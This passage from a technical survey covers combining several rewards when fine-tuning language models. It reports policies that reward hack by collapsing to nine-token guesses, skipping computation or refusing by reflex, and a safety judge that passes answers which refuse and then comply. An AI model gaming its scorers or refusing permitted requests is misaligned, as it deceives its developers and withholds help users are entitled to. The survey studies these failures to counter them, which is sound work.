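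Removing any one of the three factors lowered accuracy to between 56.3% and 57.1%, but other settings of the full method produced similar figures. When the progress factor was removed, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from AIME, where it amounts to about three of the 30 problems. The progress factor also changes little. If a reward's running average rises by 0.02 in one step, the factor falls by only about 7%.

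The damage also depended on the model and the algorithm. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base solved 8.5% of problems before training. Equal weights raised that to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. When Yuan and colleagues trained the Qwen model with PPO instead of GRPO, accuracy was 54.3% with equal weights. However, the format and length scores reached only 53.5 and 55.8, so PPO may have avoided the collapse by optimising the combined reward less.

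### Citations and correlated scores

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, equal weights raised a Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. On one task of this kind, the passages named the answer, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, equal weights improved both scores.

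Adaptive weights raised the Llama model's ELI5 correctness to 65.3, three times its original score, but raised Qwen's only from 22.2 before training to 23.5. A trained model scored correctness by checking answers against reference claims, and the same kind of score served as both reward and test. Llama's large gain may therefore partly reflect answers that suit the checker.

Chen and colleagues had found much smaller effects on the same two question sets. With two other Llama models, their inverse rule changed the average score by −0.9 to +1.0 points compared with equal weights.

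Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities separately. The scores were highly correlated and rose together, so adaptive weights had little to correct. Equal weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 79.5. ArmoRM also graded the results, so these figures can't show whether people would prefer the answers.

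Other adaptive methods also put more weight on accuracy. The weights in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* favoured accuracy and clarity over conciseness, consistent with its claim that accuracy is harder and needs continual learning. *SAW* (2026) proposes weights that depend on the stage of training. Under all these methods, the policy can still earn an easy reward without earning the hard one. The methods change the weight of the easy reward, and must do so before the policy settles into a shortcut.

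### Brevity, speed and two deliberate loopholes

Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Li and colleagues included a control policy trained on correctness alone. For the other policies, they combined correctness with one of four auxiliary rewards, two of them reasonable goals and two deliberate loopholes.

| Auxiliary reward | Condition | Can a correct response earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Solution under 200 tokens | Yes |
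| Speed | Program runs in under 60 milliseconds | Yes |
| Negative answer | Final answer below zero | On about 5% of problems |
| Instant exit | Program ends within 3 milliseconds | No |

For the programming tasks, the researchers added a large test input to each problem and kept only problems whose human-written solution took at least 10 milliseconds on that input. A program that finished within 3 milliseconds had therefore almost certainly skipped the necessary computation.

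The main runs lasted 500 steps and used no KL penalty. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. The Lagrangian method, explained below, adjusts the auxiliary weight to meet a target.

| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers | Share of answers below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
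| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

Trained on an equally weighted sum of rewards that included brevity, the policy wrote nine tokens, just enough for an answer template and a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained this way answered 1 without showing any working. The same model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and reached the correct answer, 4. The 4-billion-parameter model's guesses hardly varied. A single answer was correct 20.7% of the time, and at least one of four answers was correct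 only 22.0% of the time.

Before training in this run, a single answer was correct 4.9% of the time, probably because most responses reached the 512-token limit. Training on the equal sum raised correctness to 20.7%, but training on correctness alone raised it to 50.3%. A developer who compared the policy only with its starting point would have seen a fourfold improvement and missed the 29.6-point gap between the two training methods.

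On programming, training on the equally weighted sum of rewards did push the same model below its starting point. With a speed reward, pass@4 fell from 0.459 to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. With the instant-exit reward, the equally weighted sum reduced pass@4 to 0.108, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model stopped solving any problems.

The collapse can also come late. With the negative-answer reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the correctness-only run for most of training. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. An equally weighted sum of the correctness and brevity rewards made the same model's responses shrink to nine tokens, recover and then oscillate. Its accuracy ended at 57.9%.

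### Smaller weights and other formulas

Giving the auxiliary reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2% to 3% correct, compared with 31% when correctness was the only reward.

The 0.9 and 0.1 weighting worked for the 4-billion-parameter model in the negative-answer setting but failed for the same model with the brevity reward. This may have been because short guesses initially increased the correctness reward as well as the brevity reward. A bare guess from the collapsed policy was right about 20% of the time, while the untrained model's responses, many of them unfinished, were right only 5% of the time. Negative answers, by contrast, were usually wrong.

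Scoring the final policies on the weighted training reward helps distinguish badly chosen weights from a failure of training. In the brevity setting, the policy trained with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity scored about 0.28 on this reward, while the policy trained only on correctness would have scored 0.47. The weights put correctness first, as the designer intended, but GRPO did not find the higher-scoring policy. This fits the theoretical result that GRPO can cancel a small weight in groups with no correct answer.

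With equal weights, the collapsed nine-token policy earned a total reward of 1.21 (1.00 for brevity and 0.21 for correctness), while the gated policy would have earned only 1.14. Because the reward was higher for the collapsed policy, a better algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

The minimum rule rewards only answers that meet both conditions, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. It still collapsed when the easy reward was for brevity, because a long correct answer gets no reward either. The policy therefore gets no credit for learning to solve a problem before it learns to solve it briefly. As a result, only 20.5% of its answers were both correct and short, compared with 33.2% under gating. When the easy reward was for negative answers, the rule provided no learning signal for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 95% of problems, and the model's pass@4 stalled at 0.387, compared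 with 0.481 when only correctness was rewarded.

The Lagrangian run shows how hard it is to undo a shortcut. Li and colleagues adapted a constrained optimization method designed for imperfect reward models. It raises the auxiliary weight when fewer than half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward and lowers it when more than half do. Once the policy passed that target, the weight fell from 0.5 to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. When the auxiliary reward was for brevity, the policy still ended the run writing nine-token guesses. By then it almost never sampled a full solution, so GRPO had almost nothing better to reinforce.

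A KL penalty did not help at either strength Li and colleagues tried. With β at 0.01, training on the equal sum collapsed as before. With β at 1, the policy hardly changed, and the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed near 5%. They tested nothing between those values, so a moderate penalty might do better.

### What gating preserved and what it cost

Gating, which gives the auxiliary reward only for correct answers, prevented the collapse in every setting. When the auxiliary reward was for brevity, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. When it was for speed, the model's pass@4 was 0.595, against 0.593 for correctness alone, and its programs' average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds. The model also did not exploit the loopholes.

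The size of the bonus mattered little. Li and colleagues varied the brevity bonus λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%. Training on correctness alone gave 31.0%.

The gated brevity reward still lowered accuracy. A single answer from the 4-billion-parameter model was correct 43.8% of the time with this reward, compared with 50.3% when only correctness was rewarded. The share of answers that were both short and wrong rose from about 8% to 37%, although they earned no reward. The policy apparently learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on problems it could not. The single-prompt theory does not rule out this kind of transfer between problems.

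Gating lowered accuracy more for two Llama models with a 128-token brevity limit. Both reached 76.6% when trained on correctness alone, but only 65.7% and 62.7% with gating. The Lagrangian method also kept both models above 60%. Gating therefore stood out much less than in the Qwen experiments, partly because some of the Llama policies learned to reason within the limit.

When the primary reward is a graded score, the gate requires that score to pass a threshold, as in *GDPO*'s version. In *MMDynOpt-Agent* (2026), a model that reasons about images and text gets an efficiency reward only if its format is right and its answer score passes a chosen threshold. The paper notes that above the threshold, the weight on efficiency controls the trade-off with quality. If the threshold is 0.6, a policy could therefore let its answer score fall from 0.9 to 0.61 whenever the weighted gain in efficiency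 exceeds the loss in answer reward.

### Choosing which reward should be the gate

A designer usually knows that correctness matters more than brevity, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the gate without that knowledge. They train a separate copy of the base policy on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure each copy's KL divergence from the base policy per generated token. The reward whose copy has the smallest divergence becomes the gate.

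The test relies on shortcuts usually being rare in the base policy, which almost never answers a hard problem with a bare guess or prints a constant without reading the input. A reward that makes such behaviour common will therefore move the policy a long way. On the two Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test selected correctness every time.

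The size of the divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose a new behaviour had a probability of one in a million under the base policy and now makes up 5% of responses. The divergence is at least about 0.49 when measured on the trained policy's responses, but the same change can add no more than about 0.05 when measured on the base policy's responses, which almost never include the new behaviour. In the brevity experiment on the 4-billion-parameter model, brevity would have been chosen as the gate if the divergence had been measured on the base policy's responses.

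The test measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how important an objective is. If the base policy already follows a format almost perfectly, training on format alone will barely change it, and format may end up as the gate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. The test is therefore more useful as a warning about an auxiliary reward than for deciding what the designer values.

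### When rescaling is enough

MO-GRPO failed in all of these mathematics settings on the Qwen models, although it had worked in the translation runs by Ichihara and colleagues. In those runs, the readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward, and accuracy was a graded score, so the policy could learn from small improvements in an imperfect translation. Li and colleagues' rewards were all 0 or 1, so neither had a larger scale for MO-GRPO to correct, and a group with no correct answers gave no signal about correctness.

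Standardising can even favour the shortcut, since it enlarges the brevity reward in groups where few responses earn it.

Yuan and colleagues' results fall between these cases. With equal weights, replacing GRPO with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5%. This recovered most of the loss but left the model below its original 55.9%. Adding adaptive weights to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.2%. On Li and colleagues' speed task, MO-GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 only from 0.350 to 0.372, compared with 0.459 before training.

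On these results, rescaling is not enough when the policy can earn the easy reward by giving up on the hard one.

### Settings with no clear primary reward

The evidence for gating comes mostly from small models and artificial auxiliary rewards. No developer would deliberately reward negative answers, and a 200-token limit is severe for problems on which correctness-only training produced answers averaging 310 tokens. Yuan and colleagues' policy collapsed under a limit of 2,800 tokens, which makes the general problem more believable. But they did not test gating, so there is less evidence that gating works than that the problem exists.

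Li and colleagues also assume that one objective is primary, which may not be true of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the earlier medical example, a careful answer scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, while a refusal scored 0.1 and 1.0. If harmlessness is the gate and λ is 1, the gating formula gives the refusal 0.55 and the careful answer 0.54. The careful answer scores higher only if λ is above about 1.05, so the designer again has to tune a number.

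With helpfulness as the gate, the careful answer gets 0.64 and the refusal 0.10, which is the better result for that question. But suppose a user asks for help robbing a bank. Full compliance might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, for a gated reward of 0.5. A refusal with the same scores as before would get only 0.10, so training would favour helping with the robbery.

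## Experiments with imperfect reward models, including helpfulness and harmlessness

No program can check whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so developers rely on reward models, which make mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested how long a policy can train against a reward model before the scores become unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, trained policies against the first model and scored the results with both. The two models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent improvement came from errors specific to the first model. The test cannot detect errors that both models share, so the scores may have become unreliable earlier.

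With two such scores, a policy can push one past its reliable range while barely improving the other.

### Refusals and stock answers

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

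To check this, they tracked the two scores separately while training a 52-billion-parameter policy. The harmlessness score rose to the upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, where there were few examples. The helpfulness score stayed well within the usual range.

Refusing is an easy way to score as harmless. The policy only has to detect a risky request and reply "I can't answer that". The same reply works for thousands of requests, while a helpful answer needs different knowledge for each one. The policy can therefore learn to refuse long before it learns to give the careful answer that scored almost as well in the earlier medical example.

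The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more *harmful* of two responses. The comparisons therefore showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But little in the data trained their reward model to score such a reply above a flat refusal.

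They partly remedied the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This shifts the balance between the objectives, much as changing their weights would, but it doesn't teach the reward model to recognise a better refusal. They planned to address that by collecting new comparisons in which workers choose the best response.

*Constitutional AI* replaced the workers' harmlessness judgements with those of a language model, which compared pairs of responses using written principles. The resulting policies were almost never evasive, but with overtraining, some became too harsh towards users who made harmful requests, and some added the same reassurance to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

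Several changes seemed to help, although the evidence is mostly qualitative. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and used sixteen of them instead of one. They also clamped the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This worked better than using the unclamped labels, because when the judging model reasoned step by step, it gave one response a probability near 100%, and policies trained on those labels became more extreme.

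The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why, since a 99% label trains the reward model to score the two responses about 4.6 points apart, while a 60% label trains it to score them about 0.4 points apart. The helpfulness labels came from people and were not clamped, so clamping the harmlessness labels probably also reduced the influence of harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

The same work shows how much depends on how a component is defined. The researchers now told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness ratings of a policy trained on the older human data fell late in training, while a separate harmfulness score kept improving. The researchers suspect the policy was becoming more evasive. The older comparisons had rewarded evasion, so the policy could not have learned from any choice of weights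 that a bare refusal was a poor way to be harmless.

Refusing harmless requests is still a problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the main forms of reward hacking when models answer safety-related questions about images.

### A limit on harm instead of a weight

Once responses are safe enough, a developer may want them to be as helpful as possible rather than ever more harmless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned this preference into a training method that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

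Annotators ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where a safe response posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Separating the questions raised agreement between annotators from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The labels push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the zero is arbitrary, so a limit on the score would mean little.

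Training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ acts as the weight on harmlessness, and the algorithm adjusts it after each step:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is a small step size. If the policy breaks the limit, the last bracket is positive and λ rises. If the policy is safer than required, λ falls. The algorithm also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so at λ = 1 the reward and the cost each have half the influence, and at λ = 3 the cost has three quarters.

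In the first round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. An average cost of 5 would raise λ by about 5% in one step. The percentage increase is smaller when λ is small, so at λ = 0.1 the same cost would raise it by only 0.5%. The method may therefore be slow to react to new harm after a long safe period has lowered λ.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds, collecting new data each time. The share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. People also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which on the usual scale means they would prefer its answers about 89% of the time. By the third round the model was already safe enough, and most of that round's improvement was in helpfulness.

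### Seven fixed weights

To test whether the adaptive multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of cost. They tried multiples of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The policies trained with the two lowest and three highest multiples over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Those trained with multiples of 1 and 2 improved on both objectives but did worse than the policy trained with the adaptive method.

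This result is puzzling in the ideal setting of the earlier theory. If training works perfectly and λ settles at some final value, the best policy under the limit with a KL penalty is also the best policy for a weighted sum that uses that value as a fixed weight. A fine enough search over fixed weights should therefore match the adaptive method.

Seven weights may have been too few, since the useful range could be narrow. Timing could also matter, because a policy that starts out unsafe needs a strong push towards harmlessness early on, but the same push later may only teach it to refuse. A moving multiplier can then shrink, while a fixed weight continues to reward further gains in harmlessness. The two methods may also have differed in overall optimization pressure. Dai and colleagues' formula for the fixed-weight reward does not divide by 1 + λ, so a weight of 100 might also have made the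 KL penalty negligible.

The experiment therefore supports adjusting the weight during training, but it does not show that a fixed weighted sum cannot express the right compromise. The experiment also tested only one 7-billion-parameter model and relied on an AI judge.

A limit also has weaknesses. It applies to the average cost, so nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +9. Dai and colleagues first required every response to meet the limit, then relaxed this because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. The limit also applies to *measured* cost. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, and a policy could satisfy the limit by producing harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost.

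A designer who sets a limit on harm instead of a weight still has to choose a number. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies such a limit when training directly on preference pairs, a looser limit lowered harmlessness and raised helpfulness. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well, and a developer would tune a weight the same way. Still, "at most this much harm on average" is easier to reason about than "harm counts 1.7 times as much as help", provided that the scale used to measure harm is meaningful.

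*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. This keeps the most useful feature of the method, which is that the policy gets no reward for extra harmlessness once it is safe enough.

### Stopping a score before it misleads

Safe RLHF limits harm but puts no limit on the helpfulness score, which is also imperfect. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets a threshold for every component of the reward, to raise each score only as far as it remains a good guide to quality.

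They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human-written reply, allowing for synonyms. The other came from a classifier that checks whether the reply has the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information.

The researchers judged the results with a held-out evaluation score that averaged three measures of similarity to the human reply and three of length and variety. They chose these measures so that Goodhart's law would hold, not because the measures reflect what people prefer. The experiment therefore tests what a developer can do when overoptimisation occurs, but it can't show that overoptimisation occurs naturally in this task.

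Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks a proxy point.

The two rewards are correlated, however, so training on one also changes the other. The researchers fitted a surface, a tenth-degree polynomial, that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards, using runs that had each optimised only one. The surface's predicted peak, which none of those runs had reached, was not where the separate turning points had suggested. Policies trained to reach this joint peak did better than policies trained to reach the separate turning points. The right stopping point for one component can thus depend on the level of another. The researchers did not vary the correlation, so its exact role is less certain.

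The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the base policy while requiring both scores to *equal* their thresholds. Each score had a learned weight between −1 and 1, which rose when the score was below its threshold and could become negative when the score overshot, so that training pushed the score back down.

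A second method required each score to reach *at least* its threshold. It did almost as well, but the intent score went past its turning point, which may explain the slightly worse result. Both methods beat a fixed weighted sum. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers used ten runs to choose the best fixed weights and ten to find the thresholds.

A third version maximised the usual weighted sum under the constraint that neither score exceed its threshold. It did worse, probably because its weights oscillated. The theory behind learned multipliers guarantees only that their *average* over training converges, so the final policy may come from a point in the oscillation where the weights were poor.

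Two further tests show that the method, which depends on stopping at the right place, is fairly sensitive to errors in the thresholds. With thresholds 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off too early. Raising them by 10% led the policy to push both rewards past the point where they were useful, which hurt the evaluation score.

In the other test, the researchers trained policies for three times as long as the 128,000 steps they had tuned them for. The constrained policy's evaluation score was more stable than the fixed-weight policy's. Weights that look well chosen may be right only for a particular length of training, because the policy keeps moving in the direction they set, whereas a threshold gives it a point at which to stop.

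Finding the thresholds requires access to the true objective, to detect when quality starts to fall. In this experiment, a program could compute the evaluation score at any time, but for a real assistant the nearest equivalent is a fresh round of human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work by searching for the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, though the search sometimes settled on a local optimum. They tested only two rewards, and a search over many would be harder.

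A threshold also can't correct a policy that has already learned a shortcut. In Li and colleagues' Lagrangian run, the policy kept producing nine-token guesses after the weight on brevity had fallen to zero.

### Separate rewards for separate prompts

Several recent studies score answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness, rather than adding the two scores for the same response. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that this gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using one general preference score for every prompt.

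Under GRPO, this arrangement also removes some of the problems of scale, since the two rewards are never used in the same group. The balance between them then depends on the mix of prompts, as it did when Bai and colleagues added helpfulness prompts. But a single policy answers all the prompts, so learning to refuse harmful ones can still make it refuse harmless ones.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with a reward that depended on the type of prompt. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were general. On harmful prompts, the reward was the probability that the response was safe, as estimated by Jev, a commercial safety judge. On the other prompts, the basic version rewarded the model only for not refusing, and a second version added a helpfulness score.

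Each pair of numbers in the table comes from two training runs with different random seeds. The first results column gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer. The second gives the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. The third shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy's answers to ordinary requests over the base policy's.

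| Policy | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Win rate over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, safety and non-refusal | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, safety and non-refusal | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
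| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

Without the helpfulness score, both models gave much worse answers to ordinary requests. Refusals don't explain this for Llama, which refused less often than before. The more likely cause is that any answer that wasn't a refusal earned the full reward, regardless of its quality.

Adding the helpfulness score reversed most of the damage. It also made the Llama policies safer, so adding a component doesn't necessarily worsen results on the others. The higher win rates can't be due to longer answers, because the answers were still shorter than the base policy's.

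On Qwen, needless refusals rose well above the starting level in three of the four runs, even though the reward penalised refusals on harmless prompts. The two seeds often differ by more than the two reward designs do, so the table doesn't show whether the helpfulness score made needless refusals more or less common.

A more capable model may handle the conflict better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an early experiment in which the developers enlarged a safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, using the same data and method. Needless refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Bai and colleagues had seen something similar in reward models. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one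 with 52 billion.

### How policies found the judge's blind spots

Lee and colleagues also tracked whether the policies exploited the safety judge. They counted harmful responses that the judge rated safe with at least 93% confidence, using a second safety model to decide which responses were harmful. In their main Llama run, such responses fell from 1.48% of answers to harmful prompts early in training to 0.54% later. Other harmful responses fell faster, so these made up a growing share of the harmful responses that remained.

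Turning the judge's probability into a simple pass or fail made the outcome worse. The share of confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Yet harmful answers on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have thought the reward was working.

One likely reason is that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't capture most differences between responses. With that reward, all eight responses received the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. Lee and colleagues also point to the larger spread within the remaining groups, about 0.41 compared with 0.06, but GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel that difference.

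One run, with the open safety model WildGuard as the judge, produced real responses similar to the earlier hypothetical answer with a disclaimer at the top. Confidently passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% by one measure, and most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The main reference model flagged only 18 of these 310 responses.

The absolute figures are uncertain. Two human annotators examined responses from two runs with the Jev probability reward. Of the supposedly harmful responses that had been confidently passed, they judged only 13.3% to be harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. The judge's blind spot may partly consist of cases with no clear right answer.

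### When one score stops improving

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tracked each reward component throughout training. They wanted a model to consider harmful readings of a request in its private reasoning and still give a safe final answer. They thought exploring those readings would help the model tell when a request is innocent.

On harmful prompts, they therefore added a reward of up to 0.3 for harmful *reasoning* to the reward for a safe *answer*. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, giving every token the same combined reward.

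Answer safety levelled off early. Harmful reasoning kept increasing well beyond what the method needed and also appeared on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. According to the earlier theory about reward spread, this could be because the reasoning reward determines most of the advantage once nearly every answer is safe, even though that reward is capped.

In Kim and Kumar's training curves, helpfulness no longer declined when they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the safety reward only to the answer tokens. Both scorers and both objectives stayed the same, so the decline came largely from adding the rewards and crediting the sum to every token.

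### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Gating left a problem with requests such as robbing a bank. If helpfulness was the gate, full compliance earned more than a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a formula that OpenAI used for GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Full help with the robbery scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a bare refusal, using the earlier scores, gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. In the medical example, the careful answer gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.1 for the refusal. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. This rewards the policy for sophisticated refusals, which a model couldn't learn from Bai and colleagues' data.

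OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other used the new approach. OpenAI then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new approach gave safer responses to requests whose purpose could be either innocent or harmful. It was about as safe as the other model on plainly harmful requests, and its safe answers were more helpful. But the new approach also changed the written examples that the model first learned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

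Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores still permits trade-offs. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.54, more than the 0.5 earned by a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness. Safety acts as a strict limit only when the safety scorer gives violations a score of zero.

Multiplying the scores also depends on the harmlessness scorer being right. The careless medical answer with a disclaimer had a helpfulness of 0.5 and a true harmlessness of 0.2, but the flawed scorer gave it 1.0 for harmlessness. The product of its scores was therefore 0.50, slightly more than the careful answer's 0.48.

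## Averaged policies and policies that take the weights as input

Multiplying helpfulness by safety still fixes the trade-off before training starts, so a developer who dislikes the result has to train again. Other methods postpone the choice until after training. The developer trains a family of policies that covers many possible weights, and someone, perhaps the user, then picks one. A misjudged weight can therefore be corrected without retraining. It is less clear whether this helps when the policy can game a scorer, because every policy in the family still learns from the same scores.

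### One model per reward, then an average

The simplest of these methods comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They start from one fine-tuned model, make a copy for each reward, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone. With two rewards, this gives two sets of parameters, θ1 and θ2. They then average the two sets, number by number:

θ = (1 − λ)·θ1 + λ·θ2

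Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a complete model that takes no more compute to run than either of the two models being averaged. The developer chooses λ by trying several values on validation prompts and keeping the one that best suits the user. The usual alternative is to do a separate training run on the weighted sum of rewards for every set of weights a user might want.

Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a poor one, so the method relies on an assumption called linear mode connectivity. On each reward, the averaged model should score at least as high as the two models' scores averaged in the same proportions. This tends to hold when both models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues treat it as a working hypothesis and test it in each experiment, and it still held when they doubled the training time.

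A stronger result holds if each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, with a peak at the model trained on it. If reward i falls off equally fast in every direction, at a rate ηi, the best model for a weighted sum with weights μi is exactly an average of the trained models, with coefficients proportional to μi·ηi. Even in this ideal case, the averaging coefficient λ is not the same as a reward weight. If the first reward falls off four times as fast as the second, a user who values them equally needs 80% of θ1 and 20% of θ2. The sharpness of each peak acts as an extra weight that the user did not choose, much as spread does in GRPO.

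If the rates differ between directions, no single λ suits all the parameters. The loss then depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' rates in any direction. Suppose each specialist would lose one point of its own reward by switching to the other's parameters. With equal weights, the best average falls short of the true optimum by at most 0.03 points when M is 2 and 0.17 points when M is 10.

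This guarantee limits how far a soup can fall below the best policy on the weighted sum of the *training* rewards, so it helps little if that sum favours an exploit.

### Soups against training on the sum

For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. In one task, the model summarised Reuters news articles, with one reward model for completeness and another for faithfulness to the article. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. Soups scored 0.367, and training on the weighted sum at many different weights scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, soups did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Overall, soups did about as well with two training runs as the weighted sums did with many.

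These tests were fairly gentle. Responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long, training made one or two passes over the data, and the KL penalty coefficient was 0.05 or 0.2. On the question-answering and assistant tasks, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate, so the objectives hardly conflicted.

One set of published summaries shows how a model can score well on faithfulness by being vague. The article was about vigilante mobs in Malawi killing people suspected of being vampires. The completeness model reported the killings and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared. The faithfulness model wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." A vague sentence makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so vagueness is an easy way to be faithful, just as refusing is an easy way to be harmless. As λ moved towards the faithfulness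 model, the summaries lost details a few at a time, and a user could have chosen a λ that kept the useful ones.

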